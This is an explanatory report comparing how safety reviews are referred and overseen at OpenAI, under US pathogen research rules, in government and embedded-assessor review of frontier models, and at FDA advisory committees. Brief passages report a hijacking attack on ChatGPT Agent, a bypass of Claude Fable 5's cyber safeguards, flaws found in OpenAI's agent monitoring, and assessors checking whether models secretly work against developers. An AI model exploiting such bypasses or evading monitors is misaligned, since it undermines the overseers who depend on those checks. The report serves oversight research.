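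TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) adds that Toner found this out by asking for the documentation. The digest is a weaker source because it summarises other people's reporting, but the detail is plausible, since checking the records is the obvious way for someone outside the process to discover such a gap. It does not settle whether the joint board had refused the other two enhancements or had not yet reviewed them. If the board had refused them, Altman was denying an override; if the review was pending, he was reporting an approval prematurely. Either way, the directors would have believed that the joint board had reviewed and approved the enhancements.

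In Caillaud and Tirole's model, the sponsor controls who sees the evidence. OpenAI's directors had a simpler problem. They relied on the chief executive to report the joint board's verdict, so they could be misinformed, deliberately or not, unless the joint board sent them each finding directly.

The directors were also poorly placed to judge the models themselves. TBPN Digest reports that Toner and a fellow director, Tasha McCauley, felt they lacked the technical knowledge to assess the risks of GPT models. The directors spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add to the board. Directors in that position depend on honest reports of what the experts concluded.

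OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. TechCrunch counts the GPT-4 test in India among the warning signs that led to the decision. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. In a May 2024 interview, Toner, who resigned after his return, accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). Altman has said little about why the board dismissed him. When The Verge asked why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that "will be a better question for them".

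### An exemption that one executive checked

In a video deposition that the court saw on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". According to The Verge's report, republished by AIChief as *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she asked Jason Kwon, then the company's chief lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board.

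The Verge identifies the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, calls the board internal, so Murati may have meant either the joint board with Microsoft or a body within OpenAI.

She testified under oath, and she does not seem simply hostile to Altman, since she also criticised the directors for dismissing him and said that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". But she now runs a competing AI company, and Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. She established that two senior people gave her different accounts of the same legal advice. Altman could have lied, or he could have misunderstood a lawyer who told him that the law did not require the review, in which case company rules could still have required it. Neither The Verge's report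 nor Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) includes a reply from him to her claim.

Murati said her criticism was "completely management related", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". But for a referral rule, that kind of management problem is a safety problem. The rule worked here because the person who heard of the exemption was senior enough to call the chief lawyer and then ignore the chief executive. A junior engineer given the same message would probably have shipped the model.

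A written exemption, signed by whoever granted it and copied to the board, would have made the call unnecessary. OpenAI's later rules partly address this by letting its Safety Advisory Group settle unclear cases.

### The US rule for dangerous pathogens

US officials faced the same design question over experiments that make viruses or bacteria more dangerous. Virologists do some of this work to learn which mutations would let an animal virus spread among people, but critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape from a laboratory. In October 2014 the government halted new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the halt in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO).

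The framework applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen*. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its ability to spread or to cause disease. Strains found in nature did not count as enhanced, and the framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

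A proposal went through four steps:

1. Scientists applied to a funding agency, usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and outside experts judged the scientific merit.
2. If the agency was considering funding the work, its staff decided whether the proposal met the definition.
3. If it did, the agency referred it to a panel at HHS with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, ethics and law. The panel asked, among other things, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. It could recommend funding, funding with conditions, or no funding.
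4. The agency made the final decision.

The agency that wanted to fund the research therefore chose which proposals the panel saw, and it could reject the panel's advice on those.

In the five years to the start of 2023, agencies referred three projects to the panel. Two concerned how bird flu viruses could become able to spread between mammals. The journal Science reported in February 2019 that the panel had approved both, which HHS had not announced. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University protested in The Washington Post that the public could not see the panel's reasoning or who sat on it.

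Three referrals in five years could mean that very few scientists propose such experiments, that the definition left out work it should have covered, or that agency staff applied it leniently. The figure alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, just as 19 agreements out of 20 could not establish the influence of Heron's reviewers.

In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that HHS had given agencies no standard for deciding what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Officials could therefore reach different conclusions about the same experiment, and HHS could not be sure that its panel was seeing every proposal it should. The auditors also wanted HHS to publish more about the panel's expertise and procedures.

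In March the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts, concluded that the definition was too narrow because it focused on pathogens that were already both highly transmissible and highly virulent. An experiment that began with a milder pathogen could escape review. The board recommended extending review to any experiment likely to make a pathogen dangerous enough to warrant it, ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, and having scientists and their universities screen proposals before the agency did.

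Many virologists worried instead about too much restriction. In a commentary in January 2023, more than 150 of them argued that US laboratories already worked under strict controls and that further restrictions could slow the research needed to prepare for a pandemic. In the theory's terms, they gave more weight to false rejections. This is a reasonable objection to a wide definition, but it has less force against an agreed standard for applying whatever definition there is.

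### Two experiments that the panel did not see

NIH had funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation in New York, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH staff decided the project did not meet the definition, so they did not refer it for review. As a precaution, they required EcoHealth to report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

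In January 2023 the HHS inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that NIH concluded an experiment had passed the limit only after it received a progress report almost two years late. NIH had not followed up on the missing report. EcoHealth denied hiding anything and said it had described the results earlier. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The decision not to refer may therefore have been correct when NIH made it, but NIH failed to carry out the check it had arranged on that decision.

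The other example is from October 2022, when a Boston University laboratory posted a paper online about a hybrid virus it had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant on an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, and the early strain killed all of them. Officials learned of the experiment from the paper and the newspapers, and one at the NIH institute that had supported the laboratory told the news site STAT that the team had not made clear it planned this work. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself, that its own biosafety committee and the city's health authorities had approved it, and that it had no duty to tell the institute.

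### What came after P3CO

The White House science office issued a replacement policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It made the scientist who leads a project responsible for the first assessment. The university then reviews it, and the funding agency sends the riskiest proposals to a department-level panel. The policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", as the auditors had asked. An outcome meets the definition if experts in the field would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were not confident that it would happen.

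On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for audits, penalties of up to five years without federal research grants, and a public source of information about the projects that institutions report. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

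Meanwhile, NIH reviewed its own grants, and Nature reported that summer that the agency had identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the order. The comparison with three referrals in five years is imperfect, because the order's definition is broader and its political purpose was to stop research. Still, it suggests that the number of cases depends heavily on who applies the rule and what they expect their superiors to want.

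### What each rule left unchecked

| | Joint Deployment Safety Board | P3CO panel |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered a review | Capability thresholds that Microsoft did not disclose | A published definition, with its key phrase unexplained |
| Who applied the rule | The companies that wanted to deploy the model | The agency considering whether to fund the research |
| Who could check | OpenAI's directors and senior executives, if they knew to ask | Congress's auditors and the HHS inspector general, years later |
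| What brought a gap to light | An employee's remark, a request for documents, a call to a lawyer | A paper posted online, a late progress report, an audit |

P3CO was the better design on paper. Its definition was public, so outsiders could argue about whether a given experiment fell under it, and official auditors had the right to examine how agencies applied it. The scientists also wanted to publish, so an experiment that should have gone to the panel was likely to appear in a journal, where other specialists would notice it, though by then the virus existed. A user in India could not have noticed GPT-4 in the same way, because a search engine does not show which model wrote an answer.

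The joint board's one advantage was speed. Murati caught the disputed exemption before the model was released because she worked inside the company and heard about it at the time. Insiders can prevent omissions that auditors can usually only document, but only if someone hears of the decision, doubts it and is willing to contradict a superior.

Under both rules, most of the paperwork covered proposals that went to review, but the decisions worth checking were those not to send a proposal. Suppose an agency or a company decides over a few years that 200 proposals need no review, and is wrong about ten of them. An auditor who read a random 20 of the 200 would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one mistake, and finding one would be reason to read the rest. This would take far less work than reviewing every proposal, and the possibility of an audit would give staff a reason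 to record why they let each one through. The auditor would need a list of all 200 decisions, including small live tests and exemptions granted by word of mouth, kept by somebody other than the sponsor.

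## Outside reviewers before release: voluntary US government review and embedded assessors

Government officials and independent researchers now examine some frontier models alongside the companies' own staff. Unlike members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, they do not need a chief executive to renew their appointments. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, and they have no formal power under these arrangements to stop a release.

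### What the June 2026 order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order relies on the president's general powers under the Constitution and federal law, and cites no statute that would let officials control a model's release. It gave several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of cyberattack ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

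Officials can have the model for up to 30 days before it goes to those partners. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before the public launch, but the launch would normally come after the partners get access. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is not long to examine a model with unfamiliar abilities, given that OpenAI later gave one outside group six weeks to study a single family of its tests.

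The order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Referral is therefore voluntary and screening is advisory. A developer may withhold its model from officials, or submit it and then release it despite their objections. The definition of a covered model depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify.

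NDTV Profit reported that the White House had not published the framework when Astra went through the process, so outsiders do not know where the threshold lies, whether officials put their findings in writing, or who at the company receives them.

Voluntary testing by government staff began before the order. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes earlier agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. It found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Government testers can evidently find flaws the developer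 missed, but a short period of access before release may not give them enough time.

### Two launches that officials did restrict

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against Anthropic. It invoked export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The controls applied to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, a related model for a more select group of users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the directive barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

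The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 and then Fable 5.

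Officials acted here after Anthropic had released the models, so this was not a first review. If a model can find software flaws, a reliable way around its safeguards would be a good reason to restrict it, and the officials may have had evidence they could not share. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had wrongly approved the models or the government had overreacted.

GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, is a clearer case of a prelaunch review that changed the launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month when Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported their request to limit its release. Altman, who decides on the launch, had discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the day before, so he heard the officials' concerns directly.

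On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI described the condition more mildly, as sharing the partners' participation with the government, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and businesses. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the administration agreed to a wide launch on 9 July.

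The restricted period lasted 13 days, a rough and probably high estimate of the delay, since OpenAI might have staggered the launch anyway. The officials changed who could use the model and when, but neither Engadget nor The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* mentioned any change to the model as a result of the extra tests.

They did so before the departments' 60 days to design the voluntary framework were up. Their influence must have come from somewhere else, probably from the power that the Commerce Department had just used against a competitor. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the Anthropic suspension, so fear of similar treatment does not explain why OpenAI started cooperating, though it may explain why the company accepted terms it disliked.

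### GPT-6 Astra and the absence of objections

OpenAI submitted Astra to the government before releasing it on 3 September. Altman acknowledged that the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that officials had not come back with anything the company needed to change (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He called the review the company's "standard testing process" but would not describe it because he did not want to misstate its details (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

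The Next Web pointed out that this was less reassuring than it sounded, since the release did not need officials' approval. Officials may have examined Astra thoroughly and been satisfied, or they may have had little left to ask for, because OpenAI had already decided to withhold the most advanced cyber tools from most customers. A company whose previous model officials have just restricted has good reason to make such changes before anyone requests them, and the review would then have influenced the release without producing an objection.

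Brockman also speaks for the company that wanted the launch. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2022, when the chief executive told them about the joint safety board's approvals and one director later found that the documents did not match his account. Nothing suggests that Brockman misreported the review, but a one-page statement from CAISI would be better evidence than his summary.

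European officials did not clear Astra either. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model if its documentation is inadequate or a scientific panel issues an alert, and it can demand access to the model's source code. These powers apply to models already on the market.

### From a pilot at OpenAI to the September pledges

*Embedded assessors*, or embedded evaluators, are outside researchers who work temporarily inside a company and use some of its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had to be escorted on site and use devices that stayed in the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that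 the researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, seven weeks after Astra's launch. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose on their own anything OpenAI had redacted. The pilot ended three weeks before the launch, and OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen safeguards as it expanded its monitoring. The advice therefore probably reached the engineers in time to be useful, but it is unknown whether it reached Altman before he approved the release.

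On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic soon announced a first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's aim for evaluators to "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". That task comes closest to checking whether executives followed their reviewers' advice. The details were still unsettled.

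### Six METR researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives outside assessors the most access so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which is based on TechCrunch's account.

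Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the hidden material. These terms followed harder negotiations. Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets.

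Most evaluators will get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, and in October it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report from August. Comments made two months after a report can improve the next report, but they come too late to affect any release that relied on the first.

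Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot end their stay. But METR avoids one conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

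### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors whose work concentrates on models in training and internal use.

| Assessor | Question | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could a model secretly work against its developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and earlier training versions, training data, monitoring systems, records of suspicious behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
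| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways its own tests missed? | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Findings, except results on models that only OpenAI uses |
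| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Training runs and model internals | Lessons from the work, though OpenAI's own researchers are its main readers |

Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. A broader METR study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

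OpenAI limits whom the assessors can speak to. It approves in advance the employees Apollo may interview, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the outside teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article objects to come largely from the companies' own announcements.

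OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company said assessors can ask to meet employees not on the approved list and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking the company's safety claims.

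That answers the charge that the programme is worthless, but not the charge that OpenAI promised more. Assessors who can talk only to approved staff and have no access to Slack do not see the company as an employee would. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This gap matters more for release decisions than the lack of Slack access, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could recommend against a release and be overruled, and all four assessors could finish their work without learning of it.

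A planned second phase with Transluce may come closer. Transluce's researchers are due to spend about eight weeks at OpenAI in early 2027 and to receive information on how test results inform model release decisions.

### The White House Accord and the route to the board

Outside findings need to reach the people who decide, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides a route on paper. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to put controls on its models during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the controls work. It also agrees to name an independent board committee that receives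 reports from both.

The board committee is the most useful addition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives staff reviewers no direct way to report to the directors, but under the Accord the committee should hear from outside evaluators as well as executives. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord.

The Accord's auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company could pass that test with controls that are too weak for the model it is about to sell. The committee must see that problems get fixed, but the Accord sets no deadline for it to receive the auditor's report, so a report that arrives a month after launch would comply. Each company also finds its own auditor, with no common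 method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

### Whether publication gives advice more weight

A report published after a launch can affect the decision to launch if executives expect it. In the Heron case, executives dropped the repeat test of the filter with few consequences for themselves because nobody outside the company knew the reviewers had asked for it. If they had known that an outside evaluator would report the omission in August, they would have had to weigh a two-week delay against explaining to customers why they had skipped the test. This requires that the evaluator know what the reviewers recommended and be able to publish it.

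Rules on redaction matter almost as much as the right to publish. Apollo may not use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then suspect that the missing fact was unfavourable, though with less reason if OpenAI often refuses on routine legal grounds. Readers could not draw this inference in the summer pilot because the evaluators could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had cut.

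Publication can also make companies and their staff more guarded. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz suggests that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage other employees from being frank with the assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

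Those evaluators also had little time. They had six days on site over three visits, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An executive who wanted to release a model could fairly dismiss their conclusions for these reasons, and publishing the conclusions would not make them better supported.

So far, the review of GPT-5.6 is the outside review that most visibly changed a launch, and it worked through private meetings and a government department's power to cut off customers. The pilot reportedly led to repairs to OpenAI's monitoring. METR's work at Anthropic is a better test of whether publication has an effect, because METR can criticise the company without its consent, but that work began only in October.

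## Drug approval: how often the US regulator departs from its advisory committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States. In difficult cases it asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The committee votes in public, and the agency then makes its own decision, so researchers can count how often it goes against the advice. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the company's Safety Advisory Group.

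### From application to decision

A company that has finished testing a drug on people sends its data to the FDA, where physicians, statisticians and other scientists reanalyse it. They settle most applications without outside help. If the trials conflict or the side effects are worrying, the agency can convene one of its advisory committees, whose members are mostly academics and practising doctors, with some patient and consumer representatives.

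FDA staff and the company each write briefing papers for the advisory committee's members, and the agency writes the questions they will vote on. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 advisory committee meetings, describes a typical meeting in which the company and FDA staff give presentations, members question both sides, and then members discuss the drug among themselves and vote. Members of the public usually get a turn to speak. FDA officials then weigh the vote and the discussion, but neither binds them.

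Since 1962 a company has had to provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, and it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Since 2007 the agency has also had to send any drug with a new active ingredient to an advisory committee or explain in writing why it did not. Its explanations have been broad, and RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* cites researchers who questioned whether the agency has stable criteria for referral.

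### Two counts of disagreement

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared votes on drugs and medical devices with what the agency did within a year. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) studied only prescription drugs and followed each one until 30 November 2022.

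| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of meetings | 2008–2015 | 2010–2021 |
| Votes compared with an FDA action | 376 | 298 |
| FDA went against the vote | 83 (22%) | 36 (12%) |
| FDA was stricter than the committee | 62 | 10 |
| FDA was more lenient | 21 | 26 |

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers largely because they followed drugs for different lengths of time. Daval and colleagues also checked decisions on new drugs one year after the vote. By then the FDA had held back 22 drugs that a committee supported and approved 8 that a committee opposed, so it was stricter in about three-quarters of the disagreements, much as in the earlier study. Over the following years it approved most of the drugs it had held back and more of those that committees had opposed.

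*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 48 of the 62 stricter decisions in the first study concerned new products, 29 of which were later approved. Many of the study's disagreements were therefore delays, and leaving out those 29 would lower the disagreement rate from 22% to 14%.

A late approval after a negative vote is not necessarily an override either. Among approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was more than 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. That is long enough for a company to run another trial. Six drugs went back to a committee, which reversed its earlier vote, and the FDA then approved them. In these cases the committee had in effect made the company improve its evidence. More often the FDA did not consult its advisers again, so nobody knows whether the new data would have satisfied them.

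The FDA was much slower to act on warnings about drugs already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency went against 13 of 27 votes on measures such as a new warning label or a withdrawal. In 12 of those 13 cases, it did not take the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time, found 3 disagreements in 26 votes. Patients kept taking the drugs in the meantime, so a year's delay could do more harm here than before a launch.

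Both studies reduce a day of discussion to a single yes or no. The second counted a committee as favourable if it backed a drug for any use, and could not systematically check whether the FDA approved the drug for the same patients. If a committee backed a drug only for the sickest patients and the FDA approved it for everyone, the study would therefore count the two as agreeing.

### Why 88% agreement is weak evidence of influence

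Of the 207 new drugs that Daval and colleagues followed to the end, committees voted yes on 147 and the FDA eventually approved 162. Votes and decisions agreed for 88% of new drugs. They would have agreed about 62% of the time if the agency had approved the same number without regard to the votes, because both usually favour approval. The votes and decisions are therefore clearly related, though less strongly than the 88% suggests.

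Like Heron's reviewers and executives, the agency and its advisers could agree without any influence, because the staff's analysis goes into both the advisers' briefing papers and the reviews that senior officials read. Daval and colleagues also suggest that advisers may simply be good at predicting decisions the agency was already going to make, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants.

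The FDA can influence an advisory committee's vote because it writes the questions and appoints temporary members for particular meetings. It may have good reason to bring in a specialist in a rare disease, but choosing some of the voters can also affect the result.

The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer to its committees. In 2010 committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs the agency later approved, but by 2021 they reviewed only 6%. The agreement rate barely changed. Officials may have referred only the drugs on which they wanted advice, or they may have stopped referring drugs when they expected unwelcome advice, and the agreement rate is consistent with either explanation. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, defended selective referral in *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* (2023), arguing that sending every drug to a committee is not necessarily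 efficient.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed more often with divided committees. Officials may give less weight to a 7–6 vote than to a unanimous one, or the evidence in cases that divide a committee may be ambiguous enough that reasonable officials often reach a different view. Comparing drugs that won by one vote with drugs that lost by one vote would help separate these explanations, because the evidence for both groups should be about equally strong. If the FDA approved far fewer of the drugs that narrowly lost, the committee's verdict itself would have influenced the decision.

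### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, explaining their reasons as they went. In 2005, a panel of 32 narrowly supported keeping two controversial painkillers, Bextra and Vioxx, available. *The New York Times* then reported that ten of the members had financial ties to drug companies, as Econsalut's *Secrecy and Publicity in Votes and Debates* (2016) recounts. Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously by pressing buttons, and then each announces and explains their vote.

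Under the new method, members vote in secret, and each member's vote is then made public. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, examine this method and argue that observers had underestimated the effect of voting aloud. The FDA's stated concern was *herding*, in which members follow earlier voters instead of their own assessment.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) uses the change from voting in turn to voting at once to estimate how often members followed earlier votes. Members voting at once cannot copy anyone, so their votes show how experts behave on their own judgement. The paper's statistical model attributes to herding any remaining pattern in the votes cast in turn. It estimates that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of votes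 cast in turn were herd votes, because a willing follower often agrees with the earlier voters anyway. On a committee of 12, that is about one vote per question, enough to change the result when the vote is close.

Another explanation is that members prepare differently when they cannot wait to hear colleagues explain their votes, because they have more reason to question them beforehand. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change, or to about 32% after allowing for differences between meetings. Discussions covered a wider range of subjects, quieter members spoke more, and members put more of their questions to one another. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity.

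The recommendations may also have improved. Of the drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 were later withdrawn under the old method and 5 of 145 under the new one. With only 11 withdrawals, chance could explain the difference. The gap was larger for *boxed warnings*, the FDA's most serious label warnings. Among drugs first sold without one, the FDA later added a boxed warning to 14 of 43 under the old method and 6 of 68 under the new one.

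Voting order is probably not the only reason. The newer drugs had been on the market for less time, and 53% of them already carried a boxed warning when they went on sale, up from 39%. Officials may have begun adding warnings earlier for other reasons. All committees changed their voting method on the same day, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the reform.

Speaking order can matter even when members vote at once. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that members of a heart-device panel who were assigned to speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. If members were herding, we would expect the opposite. But the study left out unanimous votes, where herding would be most complete.

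Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used meeting transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how often the committees were right. They put the chance of a correct recommendation above 80% for seven of fifteen committees and below 50% for four. Each of the four was very good at either approving sound products or rejecting bad ones, but poor at the other. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to how members weighed the two kinds of error, and hardly at all to the quality of their information. They also estimate that cutting discussion time would generally make recommendations much worse, even if members could still read the papers.

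These estimates depend on a model of how members learn and vote, since nobody can directly observe whether a rejected drug would have worked. They still suggest that a company could appoint excellent engineers to a preliminary body and get poor advice if the engineers weigh a false approval very differently than the people they advise do.

### Eteplirsen, 2016

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, mostly affecting boys, in which muscles waste away because the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help some patients make a shortened version of the protein. The main trial treated 12 boys. The company compared their walking distances with those recorded for boys who had not taken the drug. FDA staff considered this comparison unreliable because walking tests depend on effort and on the care a boy receives.

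Families campaigned hard for approval, and dozens of people spoke in the public session when the committee met on 25 April 2016. Members voted 7–6 that Sarepta had not shown that its drug raised dystrophin enough to make a benefit reasonably likely, and 7–3, with three abstentions, that it had not shown that the drug worked.

The main dispute was inside the agency. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, favoured *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit while it runs further trials. Ellis Unger, whose office had reviewed eteplirsen, formally appealed her decision. In a second study, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%, which Unger thought was far too little to matter. He called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo".

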